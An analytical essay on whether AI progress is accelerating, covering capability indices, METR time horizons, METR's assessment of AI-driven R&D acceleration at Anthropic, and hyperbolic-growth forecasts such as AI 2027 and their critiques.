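| Capability doubles every four months | Ratio |

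Stretching the capability scale changes models' scores, but not when they reached a given level or how much compute they needed to reach it. Time and compute are measured in months and arithmetic operations, which have true zeros, so one lag can be twice as long as another and one method can need a third of the compute of another, even though "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning.

The claim that "the time horizon on METR's software tasks doubles every four months" also requires no scale of capability, because the time horizon is measured in minutes. Concluding from this that "AI capability doubles every four months" requires assuming that capability is proportional to minutes, which METR's data can't establish.

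A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one does. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a gently steepening curve into a straight line. But if a curve abruptly becomes twice as steep, smooth stretching multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so the slope still doubles. Only a scale with a kink at that level could create or hide such a break, which is a real possibility for any scale that joins easy tests to hard ones, as both the ECI and METR's task suite do.

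## Has AI progress bent upward?

Analysts have reported two abrupt changes of this kind. In 2024 the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise almost twice as fast as before. After October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup on the company's own version of the index. Faster growth in index scores corresponds to a shorter doubling time for time horizons.

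### Fitting a bend

The simplest model of a bend joins two straight lines at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − s)

Here t is a model's release date and s is the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, because the last term is zero until t reaches s. If c is zero, there is no bend. For any given s, ordinary least squares gives the other three numbers, so a computer can try every plausible date and keep the one with the smallest squared error.

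This search can find a bend even when the trend has none, because random errors put a slight bend somewhere in almost any series and the search picks the largest. A standard significance test assumes the analyst knew the date in advance, so it reports a bend too often. One remedy is to simulate many series that have no bend, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a bend as large as the one in the real data.

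The new slope is also hard to measure until many models have been released after the break. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and scores typically differ from the trend by 2 points. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the slope of a line fitted only to the new models.

| Time since the break | New models | Margin of error in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | ±10.5 points a year |
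| 1 year | 7 | ±4.4 points a year |
| 2 years | 13 | ±1.7 points a year |

If the true slope were 29 points a year, six months of data could easily give 19 or 39.

Making the two lines meet at the breakpoint reduces this error, but the estimated new slope then depends on the breakpoint's date. For example, suppose an index used to rise 15 points a year and gained 29 in the latest year. If the bend came at the start of that year, the new slope is 1.9 times the old one. If it came three months later, the index must have risen at about 34 points a year for the remaining nine months, or 2.2 times the old rate.

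The same gain could be a one-time jump of 14 points on top of the old trend. The following year would then add 15 points, whereas a lasting increase in the growth rate would add 29. Only the scores of models released after the gain can show which explanation is right.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI found that the record score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after it. In his spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd writes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, puts the break in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. The date matters because reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, can't have caused a break that came months earlier. Few models set a record in any one year,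 so it is hard to choose between the two dates.

Epoch AI checked the result against three other series. It found a similar acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, but none in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. *METR Time Horizons* reported that growth in time horizons sped up from threefold to tenfold a year, which makes the line on a logarithmic axis about 2.1 times as steep.

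Gregory Lewis, who doubts that either scale measures capability itself, suggests that both could have bent upward because the tests changed. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They were harder than the old ones and separated strong models from slightly weaker ones more sharply. If the index does not fully correct for this, steady improvement in the models will look faster once they reach the new tests.

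The index is designed to correct for this by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark. Lewis finds that the slopes are about 1.5 times as steep for benchmarks released since 2024 as for older ones. The ratio rises to about 2 when he switches off regularisation, a setting that shrinks the estimated slopes. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, it overstates gains on the new benchmarks by about a third relative to gains on the old ones. Correcting for that would reduce a 1.9-fold acceleration to about 1.4-fold. This calculation is rough and assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which Lewis doubts.

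His account of the time horizons is similar. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps in software work that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer jobs made of many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step job 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete the job 60% of the time. A small gain on single steps therefore produces a large gain on long tasks. The models' raw scores began to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

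METR's formula uses a single slope for each model across both kinds of task, which Lewis shows can produce odd results. If he changes the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

The cross-checks loosely fit Lewis's explanation. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single test that separates models less sharply. The mathematics group showed a smaller upward bend than the full index, and only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive and says he may be seeing what he wants to see. But if he is right, the index and the time horizons share a flaw, so their agreement confirms much less than it seems to.

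Comparing developers separately, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 break occurred because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Those models led the field for a while, so the frontier trend was almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024. If the break had appeared only because harder tests stretched the scale, Anthropic's trend should also have become steeper when its models reached the same scores.

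Another version of Lewis's argument survives this test. The new benchmarks may have tilted the index towards reasoning, which would have favoured whichever company first trained its models to reason. In that case, OpenAI's models really had improved at reasoning, and the index gave that improvement a lot of weight. Progress probably did change in 2024, at least at OpenAI, but it is much less certain that overall capability began to grow twice as fast.

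### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The evidence for the later bend comes mostly from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

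Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

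METR had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7-fold figure in Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model, which METR explained was because it included newer models.

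An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. Mixing internal dates with public ones could make the trend appear to bend even if progress had not sped up. If an analyst dated the latest model two months too early, a gain that took a year would seem to have taken ten months, and the slope would be 20% too high.

The 95% interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. Markus Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

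dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart with different sets of models and different breakpoints. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year after the break, which implies about 15 before it. dprkay suspected that much of the gain was a jump with Claude Mythos, a larger type of model that Anthropic first announced in April 2026. A fit that allows both a jump and a change of slope at Mythos also matches the data well, and its new slope is only 1.63 times the old one.

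| Analysis of Anthropic's index | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 times |
| dprkay, jump and bend at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, bend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos | 1.69 times |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

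All the estimates in the table are above 1, which makes some acceleration likely. But they share much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Brinsa reports more cautiously that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

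METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for measuring the acceleration, may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports. If the company's normal rate is 20% higher than the rate METR measured for that period, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.6-fold. METR also notes that the index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other kinds of work.

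### Compute, researchers or AI

Before METR's assessment, a large training run seemed a good explanation for the jump at Mythos. On Anthropic's index, Mythos was about six months of progress in two months. It also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, from which Todd inferred that it was about five times as large. A company that suddenly spends much more on one model brings future progress forward, but it can't repeat the increase every few months. Todd thought that a large training run, or chance combined with some catching up, was a more likely explanation than a speed-up caused by AI.

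METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this could mean only that the change in slope did not come from compute. Mythos could still have been a jump if its training compute was on trend and Anthropic trained the later models Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with much less compute than the trend implied.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growth in inputs explains much of the change. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle this, because research also depends on people, experiments and data. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5-fold to twofold a year. But an input that has grown at the same rate throughout can't explain a bend, because it was already contributing to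 the earlier slope. For hiring to explain the bend, it must have sped up or begun to matter more at about the time of the break.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

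AI mainly assists human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. An earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up.

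When AI makes researchers faster, their company's progress speeds up by less, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Todd gives two estimates from the time of Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd converts into progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's own survey gave a fourfold gain in productivity, which the company estimated would less than double the pace of progress.

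Both estimates fit a rule in which the pace is proportional to productivity raised to the power of 0.39. Multiplying productivity by 1.6 multiplies the pace by 1.2, and multiplying productivity by 4 multiplies the pace by 1.7. Doubling the pace takes about six times the productivity, which is half the multiple that Anthropic's staff reported in October. METR's attribution could be right even if the polls overstate the gain, but it still requires a real gain several times as large as Greenblatt's estimate from the spring.

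### Catching up with OpenAI

nostalgebraist proposes a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's line became about twice as steep in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and each was roughly straight before and after its break. The data are sparse, but neither company seems to have sped up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough. So the later break could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI.

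This would fit what has happened at the frontier. The best public scores on the ECI have risen steadily since September 2024, with no further bend. METR's time horizons also show at most a modest change. Their doubling time fell from 131 days to about 110 days (3.6 months), which makes the line only about 1.2 times as steep. If the whole field had doubled its pace, the doubling time should have fallen to about 66 days.

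But the two explanations are compatible, because AI can help a company catch up. METR says that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's explanation should apply best. The disagreement is mostly about 2026. If Anthropic was only catching up, its new slope should stay constant or fall back. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the slope should rise further as the models improve, and other companies using similar agents should also speed up.

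While Anthropic trailed OpenAI, it could improve quickly without raising the record score. Now that it leads, the frontier trend must eventually steepen too if Anthropic keeps gaining points at twice its old rate.

### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon draws on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of changes still need human editing. Between April and September, the share of proposed code changes that staff left entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% to 11.9%.

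The lab also has its own index, based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, which is 1.3 times as fast. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against an acceleration, because about six months of data can't reliably distinguish 1.3 times the old rate from no change or from a considerably larger increase. The result is also compatible with the low end of METR's range for Anthropic.

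Argon itself scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power, so its explanation is closer to Imas and Garicano's than to METR's.

Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic than the report. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement explained the faster pace of Google's models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. By then Google had released three more Gemini models besides Argon, so the situation may have changed since the report. But Kavukcuoglu was also describing his company's success against its competitors. His remark is useful as an insider's opinion, but it gives no growth rate to compare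 with October's 1.3.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can judge the reasoning about the published index, but they have to trust METR's claims that training compute did not cause the bend and that AI caused most of it.

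There are some reasons for that trust. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But the team was not unanimous, and METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

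Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished evidence makes the case for acceleration stronger than the published case. He may be right, but METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

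Anthropic's public and private estimates had already differed. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

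Outsiders could check part of the evidence later if Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, or publishes the dates on which staff began using models it has since released. Epoch AI and others could then score those models on public benchmarks and refit the line to test the size of the bend. They could not tell from this how much of the bend came from AI, because that depends on how Anthropic's researchers worked and how fast they would have worked without AI.

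## Can growth be faster than exponential?

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, its growth rate should rise as it improves. This growth is faster than exponential, and a formula for it can reach infinity at a finite date. Researchers have fitted such formulas to the world's population, its economy and AI, and the best known formula reaches infinity in November 2026.

### How feedback leads to infinity

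Suppose that a quantity's growth rate, instead of staying constant, is proportional to its level y:

growth rate = k × y

Growth is faster than exponential when a quantity's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. If the quantity starts at 1 and grows at 10% a year, it will be growing at 20% a year when it reaches 2 and 40% a year when it reaches 4. This is hyperbolic growth, y = 10 / (10 − t), where t is the time in years. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

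If the growth rate is proportional to y^p, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date for any p above zero, so even much weaker feedback has this effect. Each doubling takes 2^(−p) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when p = 1 and only about 10% less time when p = 0.15.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

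4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

| Doublings | Growth | Months, if each takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 16.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 26.1 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 million times | 35.1 | 80 |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 38.3 | 120 |
| 50 | 1 quadrillion times | 39.8 | 200 |

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. In general, the time to infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time, growth reaches infinity after 80 months, and if each takes 1% less, after 33 years. The second doubling takes 3.6 months in the 10%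 case and 3.96 in the 1% case, a difference of 11 days. Anyone forecasting the date of infinity from early data has to measure doubling times precisely enough to detect differences that small.

A quantity can grow at a rising rate without ever becoming infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months, the second 4/2 months, the third 4/3, and so on. The total time for all the doublings has no upper limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Kurzweil's double exponential behaves roughly like this.

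No physical quantity can become infinite, so any real process that follows a hyperbola must depart from it before the date when the formula gives an infinite value. It is useful to ask which part of the feedback will fail, and how early.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They fitted a curve to about two dozen estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

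population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. Von Foerster and his co-authors reasoned that because people can communicate, they work together against natural hazards, so a larger population grows faster. They joked that our descendants would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population (UN estimates) |
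|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For forty years after publication, the formula was never off by more than about 12%. In the 1960s the population was even ahead of the formula's prediction, growing a little over 2% a year instead of about 1.6%. But the actual growth rate then began to fall and is now below 1%. The formula predicted 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020.

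Population stopped following the curve because birth rates fell, from an average of about five children per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today. Fewer children died, more girls went to school, contraception spread, and parents chose smaller families. Growth therefore slowed long before the world ran out of room. For most of history, better technology had meant more surviving children, and no one could have told from two thousand years of population figures that this would stop.

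### Longer histories

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer offered a better explanation for the hyperbola. Each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so more people produce more ideas. In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more people, who produce still more ideas. The population's growth rate should then be proportional to its size, and Kremer found that it roughly was from prehistory until the middle of the twentieth century.

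He also tested the idea in a way that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the largest of these regions should have had the most advanced technology by the time Europeans reconnected them after 1500. The regions did rank in the same order by technology as by size. This supports the idea that more people produce more ideas, though there were only four regions and they differed in much besides population.

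In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson described similar data as a series of exponential eras rather than a hyperbola, with growth speeding up only in the transitions between eras. He estimated that world output doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He took the pattern as weak evidence that another transition could come within a century and bring doubling times of days.

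In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbola and fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the fitted model, the median date for output to become infinite was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the system was unstable, not as a literal forecast, and noted that growth since about 1970 had been slower than the fitted curve implied.

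The early figures are too poor to decide between Hanson's steps and Roodman's hyperbola. Ben Garfinkel made this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). For most of the past, output figures are little more than population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, and the population estimates are themselves rough. Those for AD 1 range from about 170 million to more than 300 million, and those for AD 1000 from about 250 million to 345 million. Depending on which estimates a researcher chooses, the population grew by half during that millennium or didn't grow at all. (The 1960 formula gives only 95 million for AD 1.)

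The histories agree that growth has sped up enormously over the long run. They also indicate that for growth to speed up again, more output would have to lead to more researchers, as it once did. Richer people do not have more children, but a company with more money can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI model. If those copies can do research, they would restore the link between output and the number of researchers.

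### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on this idea is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story of AI surpassing people at every cognitive task. They set these events in the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland also worked on a model to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers and do far more work than they did.

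One version of the model extended METR's time horizons. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the horizon became infinite after 45 months.

Lifland's main argument is that some future AI will be better than the best person at practically every task. It should succeed more than half the time on tasks of any length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Lifland thinks this change would be gradual.

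He also has an intuition that multiplying task length by five takes fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. An AI has to learn many separate skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. A system that can finish a hundred-year project can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course, so it would need few new skills for a five-hundred-year one.

METR calculates the 50% horizon as 2^(α/β) minutes, where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β approaches zero while α stays positive, the horizon grows without limit. GPT-5's original horizon was 137 minutes, and halving its β would have squared that number, giving 313 hours. Lifland expects the success curve to flatten eventually, but said in the interview that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

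The argument has a gap, because METR measures how often a model succeeds, not how often it beats a person. People also fail more often at longer projects, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a success rate below 50% at some length. Its horizon would then be very long but finite. Lifland prefers a definition in which the person always finishes eventually, which helps close the gap. But even if horizons must eventually become infinite, we can't infer from that whether doubling times are shrinking now, or by how much.

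### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The central complaint was that the choice of curve largely determined the result. The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so AI's current horizon and the horizon it needs have little effect. Of the two forecasters who worked on the model, one thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of human work, and Lifland thought it would need ten years.

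The table shows the time to reach each level, counting 2,000 working hours as a year and ignoring any extra speed-up from research done by AI.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Months, if each doubling takes 4.5 months | Months, if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The 15 nanoseconds come from a Reddit user who tried that value in the model's code and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. This objection is a little unfair, since the forecasters chose 10% for systems that could already do 15-minute tasks. The first two rows are harder to dismiss, because the forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but with shrinking doublings AI reaches them only eight months apart.

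titotal also showed how little the data constrain the curve. Two faster-than-exponential formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's early results about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. Yet the original model treated the 10% as certain. Even the runs that the forecasters labelled exponential were faster than that, because the model added a separate speed-up from AI's help with research. When titotal ran this speed-up backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated elsewhere that AI's help since then had sped up progress by only 3 to 30%.

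*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a long reply published later that year, rejects most of the criticisms but thanks titotal for finding some mistakes. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes "important limitations and a few outright errors". Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The authors still think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

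Lifland has since also conceded, on AXRP, that the 10% was a crude choice that had seemed roughly reasonable, and that the old model ignored diminishing returns. The model assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, progress would also be twice as fast, even though discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

In his newer model, doubling times depend on computing power and better methods instead of the calendar, and the rate at which they shrink is uncertain. But the model gives faster-than-exponential growth a 90% chance, so its results depend on that assumption more than before. A reader who switched off the shrinkage in the December 2025 version got a date of 2042 for full automation of coding. When the interviewer suggested that someone with different intuitions could just as well have the curve reach infinity in 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now. So titotal's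 main point still stands, that the model works out the consequences of a belief about the curve and is not evidence for that belief.

METR's later measurements don't settle the question either. On the original curve with a shrinking doubling time, the first 20 months contain 5.6 doublings, an average of 3.6 months each. That matches METR's estimate of November 2026, but so does a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. The two curves should soon diverge, because on the first the doubling time should already be about 2.5 months and should reach 1.2 months by the end of 2027.

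### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now relies less on time horizons. In August 2026 it wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon full automation of coding requires and people disagree about how much shorter each successive doubling gets. It now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, estimated that AI had made programmers twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. He thought a 20-fold speedup would correspond to AI that could replace programmers completely.

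The gain would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With ordinary exponential growth, it would get there in the spring of 2028. The weakness of this projection is that its estimates of speed rest partly on surveys of AI companies' employees, who may overestimate how much the tools help them.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in its scenario. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

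Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than go without it. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

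Most of their calculations no longer depend on hyperbolic growth. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, reaches the level of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the speed-up that employees report gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate. The date therefore depends more on the estimate of current speed, which moves it by years, than on feedback, which brings it forward by months.

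This makes the forecast sensitive to a single report. In the group's most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large acceleration by November was below 4%. Such a surprise may mean that the old model was wrong, as the forecasters conclude, but it is also a reason to check the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), accepts that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear an AI catastrophe think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

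### When research speeds itself up

AI-driven research accelerates without limit only if research output grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists express this with a formula for technological progress:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^b

A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

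When people do the research, R grows only if companies hire more of them, as chip firms did to sustain Moore's law. If AI does the research, R rises with A. Suppose R is proportional to A^m. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λm − b), which is the y^p of the earlier example with p = λm − b. If λm is greater than b, growth is faster than exponential and the formula reaches infinity. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λm is smaller, AI keeps improving but its growth rate falls, even though AI does all the research.

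The ratio r = λm/b is easier to estimate than its parts. Each time the total research done so far doubles, research output doubles r times, and the next doubling of the total takes 2^(1−r) times as long. The table assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and the first doubling takes a year. The lowest and highest values of r in the table are the ends of a recent estimate's range.

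| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 46% longer | never |
| 1 | the same | never (exponential growth) |
| 1.07 | 5% shorter | 21 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.4 years |
| 2.52 | 65% shorter | 1.5 years |

An r just above 1 is enough for the mathematical explosion, but the process would take decades, and it could run into limits long before it became fast. As an extreme case, Lifland notes that if software were already close to the best that is physically possible, an AI that made research a million times faster would still achieve very little.

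### Two conditions instead of one

Using a single ratio assumes that research is one kind of work, so enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant researcher. Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do. Tadepalli holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

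Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. In Tadepalli's model, even with unlimited computing power, research output can't exceed the human-only level multiplied by

(1 / share of tasks that need people)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well more work on some tasks makes up for less on others. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, output can rise at most about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If extra work on one task can't make up for less on another (σ = 0), the limits are 2-fold and 10-fold.

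Greater capability alone can't make growth faster than exponential either. An AI that learns more tasks has to spread the same chips over more work, so the total supply of research labour doesn't grow. That supply grows only if efficiency gains let the same chips do more work.

Efficiency and capability must therefore both have returns above 1, and the lower return limits the pace. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines several estimates into growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two rates, which is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The return for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because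 the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

The more robust result is that efficiency is probably the weaker side, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Researchers also disagree most about efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess for progress in training methods is tenfold a year, which would give a return of about 2.7. The low end of its range, twofold, would give 0.8. These figures are for the computing power needed to train a model, but Tadepalli's argument depends on the computing power needed to run one. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

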